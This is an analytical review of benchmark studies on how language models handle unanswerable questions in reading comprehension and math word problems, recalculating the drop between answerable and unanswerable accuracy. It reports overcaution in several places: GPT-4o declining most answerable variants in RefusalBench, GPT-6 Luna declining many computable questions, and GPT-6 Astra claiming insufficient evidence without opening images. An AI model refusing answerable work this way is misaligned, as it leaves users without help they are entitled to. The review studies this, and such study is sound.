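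In reading tests, several questions often share a passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and found that allowing for shared passages made them three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, several paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. For SQuAD 2.0, one could repeatedly draw whole passages with all their questions, at random and with replacement, and recalculate the drop each time. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

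## How large the drop is in reading comprehension

The best reader in 2018 scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0. Fine-tuned readers passed the human score in March 2019 with 89.47, ten months after the first results, according to the AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University. On SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions, readers took 25 months to match people. By 2020, the best scores were 95.38 on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.01 on SQuAD 2.0, so the gap between the two versions had shrunk from 19.5 points to 2.4. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable. If the best reader on that version was no better at answerable questions than the best one on SQuAD 1.1, it scored at most about 5 points lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

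These reading models had trained on the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions. General-purpose language models did worse on the test. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, beat fine-tuned models on some tasks, but not on SQuAD 2.0, according to the AI Index.

In *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System*, Bahak, Taheri and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without training it on the task. It scored 44.4% exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and 18.1% on SQuAD 2.0. The best fine-tuned model in the comparison scored 90.6% on SQuAD 2.0. Bahak and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's lower score on SQuAD 2.0 to false answers.

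False answers can't be the whole explanation, though. If ChatGPT had been as accurate on the answerable half of SQuAD 2.0 as on SQuAD 1.1, and had given a false answer to every unanswerable question, its exact-match score would still have been 22%, which is higher than its actual score. The F1 scores don't fit the exact-match scores either. Both metrics should imply the same abstention rate, because on an unanswerable question both give full credit for abstaining and none for anything else. But on the same assumption about the answerable half, the F1 scores (67 on SQuAD 1.1 and 56 on SQuAD 2.0) imply that ChatGPT abstained on about 45% of the unanswerable questions, while the exact-match scores imply a rate below zero.

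The procedure is unclear too. For SQuAD 2.0, ChatGPT first had to say whether the paragraph contained the answer and then, if it said yes, give the answer. Bahak and colleagues write that they evaluated only questions whose answers are in the text, which would leave out the unanswerable ones. They also write that asking in two steps improved the results, but in their table the two-step prompt has an F1 of 37 and the one-step prompt has 67. The fall from 44.4% to 18.1% therefore can't be used to measure the drop.

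### Eight results on the same 10,000 questions

Sekharan and colleagues published much clearer figures, using 4,990 answerable and 5,010 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0's public validation set. Five models answered them zero-shot with the same program-optimised prompt, which had done best in a pilot. The output format included an empty list for abstentions, which indicated that a model could decline to answer. The researchers also fine-tuned the three open-weight models on 87,000 questions from the training set, half of them unanswerable.

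The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. The first drop uses exact match and the second uses willingness to answer.

| Model | Exact match, answerable | Willingness to answer | Unanswerable accuracy | Drop, exact match | Drop, willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 96.7% | 91.5% | −12.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 96.6% | 88.7% | −4.2 | 7.8 |
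| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.7% | 97.6% | 71.1% | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3% | 97.8% | 60.2% | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% | 97.9% | 48.9% | 15.9 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 93.9% | at least 93.9% | 94.6% | −0.7 | −0.7 to 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 80.9% | at least 80.9% | 94.0% | −13.0 | −13.0 to 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 93.8% | at least 93.8% | 88.1% | 5.7 | 5.7 to 11.9 |

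The fine-tuned models have a range in the last column because the published counts don't separate their false abstentions from their wrong answers.

Llama 3.3 70B seems to have no drop when answers are scored by exact match, yet it gave false answers to 29% of the unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on answerable questions is low mainly because 1,294 of its answers didn't match a reference. Some of these were surely wrong and others were correct paraphrases, but nobody has checked how many of each there were. If answers were scored by whether they are correct, the drop could be anywhere from 0.5 to 26.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16 to 49 points for Llama 3 8B.

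Willingness to answer was almost constant across the five zero-shot models, between 96.6% and 97.9%, while accuracy on unanswerable questions ranged from 49% to 91.5%. The better models therefore didn't reduce their false answers by abstaining on everything difficult. Claude abstained on 3.3% of the answerable questions and Llama 3 8B on 2.1%, but their false-answer rates were 43 points apart. With about 5,000 questions in each half, the sampling error on the willingness drops is about 1 to 1.5 points, or somewhat more after accounting for questions that share a passage.

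Fine-tuning raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 34 for gpt-oss-20b and 39 for Llama 3 8B. Exact match on answerable questions also rose, by 22, 9 and 29 points respectively. Much of the gain on answerable questions may come from learning how long a reference answer usually is, because in over 90% of their failures on these questions, the untuned models gave an answer that didn't match the reference rather than abstaining.

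The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B matched the label or a reference answer on 94.2% of all questions, compared with 90.9% for the best system on the official leaderboard and 86.8% for people. The leaderboard uses a hidden test set and Sekharan and colleagues used public questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, although they present their result as a new record. They tested the fine-tuned models only on SQuAD 2.0. The older models that Tran and colleagues fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 did 30 points worse on unanswerable questions made by pairing questions with other paragraphs, and the new models may have the same weakness.

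### Re-grading the answers that didn't match

Sekharan and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to re-grade the Claude and Gemini answers that had failed exact match. In one version, they gave it the reference answers and had it grade whether the answer meant the same as any of them. In the other, they gave it the passage and question instead and had it grade whether the passage fully supported the answer. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and an answer needed at least 0.95 to pass.

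Of Claude's 888 non-matching answers to answerable questions, 315 passed the comparison with the references and 846 passed the comparison with the passage. Of Gemini's 599, 247 passed the first comparison and 563 passed the second. More than half of Claude's 888 answers overlapped with a reference in meaning but added or left out something the judge considered important. Many of these can still be good answers, since a crowdworker may have highlighted only part of a longer phrase as the reference.

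| How answerable questions are graded | Claude: accuracy | Claude: drop | Gemini: accuracy | Gemini: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 78.9% | −12.6 | 84.6% | −4.2 |
| Also accept the same meaning as a reference | 85.2% | −6.3 | 89.5% | 0.8 |
| Also accept full support in the passage | 95.9% | 4.4 | 95.9% | 7.1 |

In the last row, both models have 4,783 correct answers. Gemini's lead of 283 on answerable questions disappears, so it seems to have come from wording answers more as the crowdworkers did. The last row is probably closest to what a user would call correct, if the judge is reliable. Its drops are also close to those measured by willingness, because the judge found few wrong answers among the answerable questions.

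### Label errors or a lenient judge

The drops of 4 and 7 points still depend on all the labels on the unanswerable questions being right. When the judge compared the false answers with the passage, it accepted over 90% of each model's. If the judge was always right, only 41 of Claude's 426 false answers and 47 of Gemini's 564 were real mistakes, and both models abstained on about 99% of the questions that truly lack an answer. The 99% is an upper limit because the judge didn't review any abstentions, some of which may also have been on mislabeled questions.

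A large part of this is believable, because Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7 wrong labels in 100 when they checked. At that rate, about 350 of the 5,010 questions have an answer in the passage. If the models abstain on these as rarely as on other answerable questions, the correction for label errors given earlier raises Claude's estimated accuracy on truly unanswerable questions to 98.1% and Gemini's to 95.2%. Their drops by willingness become −1.4 and 1.4 points. If 3% of the labels are wrong, which is also consistent with such a small sample, the drops would be 2.5 and 5.2 points.

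But the judge probably accepted too many of these answers. Claude gave 426 false answers, so on the same assumption at most about 440 labels, or 8.8%, are wrong. The judge accepted 517 of Gemini's false answers, so it would have been mistaken on at least about 70 of them. This argument is weaker if mislabelled questions are unusually confusing, because Claude may then have abstained on more of them.

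The results of the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B are another reason for doubt. It gave only 270 false answers, so it must have abstained on at least 247 (48%) of the 517 questions where the judge accepted Gemini's answer. It abstained on at most 6% of the questions labelled answerable. Unless it had merely learned to recognize the crowdworkers' style, many of the 517 have no answer in the passage.

Probably a few hundred labels are wrong and the judge is somewhat lenient. A researcher could measure that leniency by giving the judge the crowdworkers' tempting wrong answers and counting how many it accepts. People would still need to read the accepted answers, because an answer marked wrong may be right if the question is mislabelled.

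Label errors matter little for the weaker models. Llama 3 8B gave 2,558 false answers, and even 440 wrong labels would leave more than 2,100 of them. With 7% wrong labels, its drop by willingness falls only from 49 to 45 points. On SQuAD 2.0, label errors could account for all of the small drop in Claude and Gemini, but they can't explain the large drop in the untuned open-weight models.

### A high score that hides a large drop

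In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models on 1,420 SQuAD 2.0 questions about aviation and space, 24.6% of which are unanswerable. The prompt told the models to reply "No answer" if the passage was insufficient. The researchers report F1 scores of 0.88 or higher for telling answerable from unanswerable questions and call the models' abstention strong.

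The published precision, recall and accuracy fit together only if "answerable" is the category being detected. Three quarters of the questions are answerable, so a model that never abstained would already score 0.86. The results still allow unanswerable accuracy to be worked out. Llama 3.1 8B tried to answer 97.5% of the answerable questions and sorted 87.8% of all questions correctly, so if *U* is its unanswerable accuracy,

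$$0.878 = 0.754 \times 0.975 + 0.246 \times U, \quad \text{which gives } U = 58\%.$$

The other figures below come from the same calculation. They are for ordinary answer generation, in which the model puts its evidence in brackets, not for the decoding method that Signé and colleagues propose.

| Model | Willingness to answer | Unanswerable accuracy, one passage | Drop, willingness | Unanswerable accuracy, four extra passages |
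|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.5% | 58% | 39 | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.5% | 56% | 43 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 99.3% | 41% | 59 | 26% |

These drops are similar to those of the untuned models that Sekharan and colleagues tested, although the prompt and selection of questions differed. Adding four related passages to the original one lowered unanswerable accuracy by another 6 to 15 points, while the models' tendency to answer stayed about the same. The added text contains more plausible wrong answers. It may also contain some correct answers, since a fact missing from one Wikipedia paragraph can easily be in the next. Signé and colleagues kept the original labels, so those questions would still be counted as unanswerable.

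### Conversations with documents

Many people encounter this problem in chats where a program searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model along with the conversation so far. *MTRAG* (2025) tested models on such conversations, and scores generally fell when the documents answered only part of a question or none of it. Results on unanswerable questions differed widely between model families. Its successor, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), raised the share of unanswerable and partly answerable questions from 15% to 28%.

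SemEval, a yearly competition for language-processing systems, ran a task of this kind in 2026. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry and gives separate results for some of its models. The quality score for answerable questions combines three measures of how well a reply fits the reference and the documents, so subtracting the abstention rate from it would not give a valid measure of the drop.

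| Model | Quality on 285 answerable questions (0 to 1) | Abstained on 97 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.78 | 79.4% |
| Meno-Lite (7B) | 0.68 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.78 | 23.7% |

Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B were equally good on answerable questions but 56 points apart on unanswerable ones. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even with only 97 questions. The instructions can't explain it either, since all three models got the same kind of prompt with four examples. One example showed the situation tested here, a question with no documents followed by a reply that declined to answer.

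However, all 97 questions came with no passages, so a system could score 100% by checking whether there was any text. Bondarenko and colleagues did this in their entry, replacing the reply with "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were empty, and they criticise the test for allowing it. Wen, Howe and Wang found that models often treat a question without a passage as a quiz question, so Qwen2.5-32B might do much better if it were given an irrelevant document to reject.

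Meno-Lite is a 7-billion-parameter model derived from a Qwen2.5 model. Its developers trained it further to answer from documents, partly on conversations from this same task, and it abstained more than twice as often as the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. Bondarenko and colleagues don't report results for the 7B model before this training, so the training's effect is uncertain, but the difference is in the same direction as the fine-tuning results on SQuAD 2.0.

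The ranking changed again on questions that were too vague to have one answer, such as when "the season" of a television series began. The right reply was usually a clarifying question, such as which season the user meant. Qwen3-235B, a newer and larger Qwen model, scored 0.57 on these questions, and Claude Haiku scored 0.34. A model that is good at detecting missing documents may therefore be poor at detecting ambiguous questions.

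### Six kinds of defect in more than 30 models

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) systematically varied the kind of defect. It started with 100 Natural Questions items, each with its passage, that the leading models in the study had all answered correctly. Language models then altered the questions or passages in 176 ways, and the test included only alterations that four models all approved, which left 1,600 items. A second set of 1,506 items came from 100 questions with several documents each. One person reviewed 180 items from each set and accepted 93.1% of the first sample and 88.3% of the second.

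Some alterations are deliberately mild, and the model should still answer. For the rest, it should return the code for the kind of defect. An abstention with the wrong code counts as a failure, so the published "refusal accuracy" is lower than unanswerable accuracy as defined here. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the single-passage questions, at 73.0%. On questions with several documents, it scored 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%.

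Muhamed and colleagues also published how often models gave each kind of reply, averaged across models, which separates abstaining from naming the reason:

| Defect | One passage: answered anyway | One passage: right reason | Several documents: answered anyway | Several documents: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 11.5% | 88.1% | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | 82.7% | 44.2% | 42.2% |
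| False premise | 4.3% | 53.2% | 11.9% | 53.3% |
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 7.6% | 52.8% | 2.7% |
| Asks for an opinion or prediction | 9.5% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 26.1% |

A question has the wrong level of detail if, for instance, it asks for a city's average income and the passage gives only two people's salaries. When given one passage, models abstained on 94% of such questions but gave the right code for only 8%. They usually chose the code for missing information, which seems a reasonable description of the problem. Refusal accuracy can therefore be low just because a model chose a different category from the one marked correct.

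Models should have answered the mildly altered questions, but did so 65.7% of the time with one passage and 54.1% with several documents. Comparing these rates with those for the questions with missing information gives a drop by willingness of −23 points with one passage and +11 with several documents. Models were too cautious with one passage, and with several documents they were even more cautious on answerable questions yet gave many more false answers. Some of those false answers may be defensible, because another document might supply the deleted fact, and the reviewer rejected more items from this set. Muhamed and colleagues also describe cases in which a model attended to an irrelevant document and ignored the relevant one.

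GPT-4o was the most extreme case with one passage. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Its accuracy was therefore more than 55 points higher on the unanswerable questions (a drop below −55 points). The prompt listed six reasons to refuse, which probably encouraged refusals, and GPT-4o may have treated the mild alterations as real defects. The model isn't overcautious in general, since it gave false answers to most of Ouyang's longest food-price problems.

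Older open-weight models did much worse. Refusal accuracy stayed below 17% in Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 5% to 19% between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models, and roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Training OLMo 2 models further on preferred and rejected replies added 2.8 points on average. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens added less than one point.

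### A model from late 2026

The SQuAD 2.0 results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not hold for newer models. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but on medical multiple-choice questions without a passage. GPT-6 Sol chose the right option for 94.6% of the answerable questions but only 8.6% of the 162 questions where the right option was "I don't know or cannot answer", a drop of 86 points. Without reasoning, it chose that option for only 4.3% of the 162.

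Many of these questions concern an organ that doesn't exist, and "None of the above" was also available. Another model in the test, Jev, chose that option for 38 of the 100 questions about the invented organ, which looks more like scepticism than a false answer. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 86 points. The models also got no warning that some questions were unanswerable. GPT-4o had gone from 3.7% to between 44% and 52% on this test when the prompt included a warning. The GPT-6 Sol result is best compared with results from other tests that give no warning, and it gives reason to doubt that newer models abstain reliably without being told to.

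### What changes the drop most

Fine-tuning has the clearest effect, because Sekharan and colleagues compared the same models on the same questions with and without it. It raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 23 to 39 points. The type of question matters about as much. Muhamed and colleagues found that the rate of false answers ranged from 4% to 50%, depending on what made the question unanswerable. When the cause was missing information, the rate was 45 points higher with several documents than with one passage.

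Differences between families can be even larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-32B are 56 points apart, but they also differ in age and training. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are closer in age and ability, are only 3 points apart on SQuAD 2.0. The effect of model generation is even harder to isolate. Llama 3.3 70B is newer than Llama 3 8B, and its abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 22 points higher, but it is also almost nine times as large.

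Someone choosing a model to answer questions about documents should give most weight to results on similar questions with a similar number of documents. A small drop on SQuAD 2.0 is weak evidence that a model will handle unanswerable questions well in a search tool that gives it ten documents at a time, especially if the model was fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0.

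## How large the drop is in word problems

Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of five small reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable problems from two mathematics datasets, UMWP and SUM. UMWP consists mostly of grade-school arithmetic, while many of the problems in SUM come from contests. They tested the models on 300 answerable and 300 unanswerable problems from UMWP and 284 of each from SUM. Two of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The other three, whose names begin with "R1-Distill", are older Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

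The prompt allowed the models to answer "I don't know" and told them to use only the information in the problem, without adding assumptions.

| Model | SUM: answerable | SUM: unanswerable | SUM: drop | UMWP: answerable | UMWP: unanswerable | UMWP: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.0% | 16.9% | 45 | 77.7% | 30.7% | 47 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.7% | 21.1% | 49 | 90.3% | 47.7% | 43 |
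| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.4% | 37.0% | 33 | 90.0% | 49.7% | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 47.2% | 14 | 94.3% | 80.0% | 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.6% | 54.2% | 12 | 94.3% | 82.3% | 12 |

In this sample, the size of the drop depends more on the model than on the dataset. Each model's drop differs by at most 7 points between the two sets, which chance could easily produce with about 300 questions in each half. Even the R1-Distill model with the smallest drop lost about 20 points more than either Qwen3 model on SUM, and 26 points more on UMWP.

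A model can have the same drop on two sets of problems but handle the unanswerable ones much worse in one set. Qwen3-8B dropped 14 points on both UMWP and SUM, but it abstained on 80% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP and only 47% of those in SUM. The drops match because its accuracy on answerable problems was also 33 points lower on SUM. If Qwen3-8B attempted every answerable problem, its drop by willingness would be 20 points on UMWP and 53 on SUM, but the published figures don't show how many answerable problems it declined.

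The drops in the table would probably be larger if the prompt didn't mention abstention. In Li and Gu's test, an instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions cut the 8B Qwen3 model's drop by about three quarters. Counting an abstention only when the model also gives the right reason makes a smaller difference, increasing the drops by 2 to 8 points.

### Invented quantities and unfinished working

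When the models failed an unanswerable problem, they either gave a false answer, usually by inventing what was missing, or reached the 10,000-token limit before finishing. The percentages below are shares of all unanswerable problems in each set.

| Model | SUM: false answer | SUM: unfinished | UMWP: false answer | UMWP: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 55.3% | 53.3% | 16.0% |
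| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.0% | 53.9% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 25.0% | 38.0% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 36.3% | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.9% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 0.3% |

Qwen3-8B gave false answers about equally often on both sets. Its lower abstention rate on SUM comes almost entirely from replies that never reached an answer. On the contest problems, the model more often failed to reach an answer than invented one.

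The R1-Distill models gave fewer false answers on SUM than on UMWP, but probably only because so many of their SUM replies hit the length limit before finishing. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained in 38% of its finished replies on SUM and 37% on UMWP. With a longer limit, some of the unfinished replies would have become abstentions and others false answers, in unknown proportions.

One SUM problem shows how a reply can fail to end. The task is to compute [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], but the definition of ⊗ is missing. The result is 0 if ⊗ means multiplication and −6 if it means subtraction. In one reply, the model pointed out that the operation was undefined and abstained. In another, it kept returning to the wording of the problem with new ideas about what it might imply, including that the problem lacked information and that ⊗ might be associative, which would make the result 0.

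Most of the models also wrote more when a problem had no answer. On UMWP, R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged about 1,830 tokens on unanswerable problems and 610 on answerable ones, although it abstained on fewer than a third of the unanswerable ones. The Qwen3 models used about the same number of tokens on SUM's answerable and unanswerable problems.

### Contest problems with a contradiction

The models in that study are small, but larger models don't always have smaller drops. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, tested some of the strongest models of the time on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They used 60 original problems from 2024 and 2025 and 47 unsolvable ones, which a DeepSeek model made by adding a contradiction to solvable problems.

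| Model | Solvable problems | Contradictory problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 21.2% | 74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9% | 14.8% | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 40.3% | 45 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 61.7% | 42.5% | 19 |

Gemini 3 was the best of the four at solving the contest problems and had the largest drop. The margins of error are wide because there were so few problems, about 13 points either way for Gemini and 19 for GPT-5.1, but a drop of 74 points is too large to be due to chance.

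The contradictions may be unusually hard to find. After writing each problem, Peng and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to look for the contradiction. If it found nothing, they told it what the contradiction was and kept the problem if it then agreed. The set can therefore include contradictions that a strong reasoning model missed when it was looking for them, so a model that overlooks one of these hasn't necessarily made an obvious mistake. The researchers also checked the final test problems by hand, so the labels are probably mostly right.

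The same models did far better on unsolvable puzzles, such as mazes without a route or sets of four numbers that can't make 24. On six sets of puzzles, Gemini's results ranged from a 2-point gain to a 10-point drop when the puzzles were unsolvable. GPT-5.1 did better on the unsolvable version of every puzzle, though on one type it solved only 8% of the solvable ones. Searching a maze for a route will show that there isn't one, but in a contest problem, a model can often calculate an answer from some of the conditions without noticing that another condition conflicts with them.

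These puzzles don't quite fit the definition of an unanswerable question, because you can tell from the maze that there is no route. Still, Gemini's results show that the stable drops on SUM and UMWP, which contain similar kinds of edits, don't generalise. A model's drop can change by more than 70 points on another kind of question.

### Flawed questions from mathematicians

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate refusal test made of 99 problems with unintentional flaws. The researchers paid mathematicians and students to write new problems, and reviewers rejected some because they contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer. The test uses 99 of these rejected problems. A response gets the point only if it identifies what is wrong with the problem. It scores zero if it gives a specific answer or declines without discussing whether the problem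 makes sense.

The main collection contains 702 easier problems, ranging from high-school contests to early graduate work, and 340 harder ones. The table gives the average score over three attempts, except in the second column, which shows how many flawed problems each model diagnosed at least once.

| Model | Flawed problems | Flawed, at least once in three | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
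| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 63.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% | 61.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 72.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 71.7% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.1% | 55.6% | 67.1% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 47.5% | 70.7% | 18.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.4% | 66.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6% | 35.4% | 40.9% | 5.7% |
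| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 51.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% | 56.2% | 8.0% |

No model reached an average of 50% on the flawed problems. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest average but scored near the bottom on the harder problems. Qwen3-235B almost never diagnosed a flaw, although much smaller Qwen3 models abstained on about 80% of UMWP's unanswerable problems. The two tests differ in difficulty and grading strictness, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

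A drop calculated from this table would be misleading. GPT-5's would be 29 points if the flawed problems were compared with the easier answerable ones and −17 if they were compared with the harder ones. The flawed problems aren't altered versions of either group, and nobody knows how hard they would be without their flaws. Son and colleagues also chose most of the answerable problems partly because certain models had failed them. A problem from their main submission system counted as harder only if several large open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, failed it, which lowers those two models' scores.

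The second column shows how inconsistent the models are. GLM-5 diagnosed 73 of the 99 flaws at least once, but it also failed at least once on at least 36 of those 73 problems. A single attempt per question can therefore misrepresent what a model is able to notice. More reasoning didn't clearly help GPT-OSS-120B diagnose flaws. With greater effort and five times the token limit, the share of harder problems it solved at least once rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of flaws it diagnosed at least once fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

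### Missing premises without a warning

The Missing-Premise Benchmark, from *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, is closer to ordinary use. It has 274 mathematical, logical and everyday word problems, each with a missing or altered premise. One puzzle originally gives enough clues to work out who is sitting in the middle of a row of five girls. In the altered version, the only clue is that Rekha is sitting with Shalini and Neetu, but a model still named one girl as the answer.

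Scores run from 0 to 100, and a reply that declines to give a definite answer earns at least 50, so a model's score puts an upper limit on its abstention rate. GPT-5 scored 20.1, the highest of the models listed, which means it abstained on at most about 40% of the problems. The table applies the same calculation to some of the other models.

| Model | Score | Highest possible unanswerable accuracy |
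|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B, direct answer | 12.3 | 25% |
| QwQ-32B | 9.8 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 6.8 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.2 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 8% |

Even in the best case, GPT-5 gave a definite answer to at least 60% of the problems, with or without stating what it had assumed. Its drop in accuracy is unknown because the paper doesn't report accuracy on the original versions.

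The paper's published scores are also inconsistent. GPT-5 scores 20.1 overall, but its highest score on any of the six types of edit is 11.5. An average over all the problems can't exceed the highest group average, so either the breakdown measures something else or one set of numbers is wrong. The upper limits are therefore only as reliable as the overall scores.

The low scores partly reflect the lack of a warning. The same paper tested a Qwen3-8B model that its researchers had trained only on answerable problems. On UMWP, it scored 8.8 on the same scale, which means it abstained on at most 18% of the unanswerable problems. When the prompt also told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it did so on 74% of them. On SUM, it abstained on at most 19% without that instruction and 52% with it. The grading also differed, but the added instruction seems to explain most of the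 increase. GPT-5 might also do much better with such an instruction.

### The latest models

Researchers don't seem to have published accuracies on answerable and unanswerable word problems for Claude Opus 5.5, the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4. The nearest results for some of these models come from *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on questions about satellite images. The agents can use tools, and every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence". The test includes 459 runs on questions that an agent can answer by calculation and 36 on questions without enough evidence.

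| Model | Abstained, too little evidence | Abstained, computable | Drop, willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 0.0% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 0.0% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 0.7% | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0.4% | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 of 36 | 11.8% | −1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 41.4% | −33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | 86 |

The best models separated unanswerable questions from computable ones almost perfectly. GPT-6 Luna caught most of the unanswerable questions but also declined to answer a large share of the computable ones. The sample is small, since the 36 runs appear to cover only 12 questions.

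The result may not carry over to word problems, where a model has to notice that information is missing without a hint from the answer format. A model's abstention rate can also vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 97% of these runs, but on the medical questions described earlier, it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" only 9% of the time when that was the right option.

Some new models also abstain when they should have examined the evidence further. On questions that require recognising something in the images, GPT-6 Astra reported insufficient evidence in 39% of runs, mostly without opening an image. GPT-6 Sol reported insufficient evidence in 5%. Astra's nearly perfect score on the questions with too little evidence may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to abstain.

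*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 tasks that most people find easy. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. In about 8% of the wrong replies from all 18 models, or less than 1% of all replies, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. This doesn't show that models rarely answer unanswerable questions, because most of the tasks have an answer and so gave the models no opportunity to make this mistake.

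### Children and the age of the captain

People also give numerical answers to senseless problems. In the best-known example, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. In a 1980 study by IREM, a French institute for mathematics teaching, 78% of first- and second-graders calculated an answer from the two numbers, such as 26 + 10 = 36.

Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, describe two ways pupils solve word problems. A pupil can picture the situation and work out which calculation fits, or go straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation. The shortcut works for most school exercises, but it fails on a problem in which Steve has four 2.5-metre planks and wants to know how many 1-metre planks he can saw from them. Dividing the total length gives 10, but each plank yields only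 two, so the correct answer is 8. A child who adds sheep and goats may know that the answer makes no sense but believe that the teacher expects a number.

The researchers then gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and graded the replies by hand. They had each model attempt every problem five times, telling it only that it was solving a mathematical word problem. Of the 287 problems, 213 were standard exercises and 27 were senseless, meaning they lacked information or described something impossible.

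The reasoning model o3 solved every standard exercise in all five attempts. On the senseless problems, it did an ordinary calculation without comment 29% of the time and noted something odd but calculated anyway another 16% of the time, so its accuracy fell by at least 45 points. All five models declined to answer in about a third of cases, and o3's drop would be about 67 points if only those replies counted as abstentions. Most of the remaining replies changed the problem or stated an assumption. With only 27 problems, either figure could be off by almost 20 points.

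The models did best on the type of problem that had fooled the children. Most of their refusals to answer were on questions like the captain's age, which have no visible connection to the numbers given. The captain problem is also famous, so it was probably discussed in their training data. The models had more trouble with less obvious defects. For instance, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches and continued after describing the result as "unusual".

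Several of these subtler problems come from SVAMP, a widely used set of supposedly ordinary exercises. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 of its problems at random and judged nine of them senseless. The four newer models scored between 91.6% and 93.2% on this sample. One of them, o3, got every standard exercise right, so its lost points must come from the odd problems, and probably mostly from those nine.

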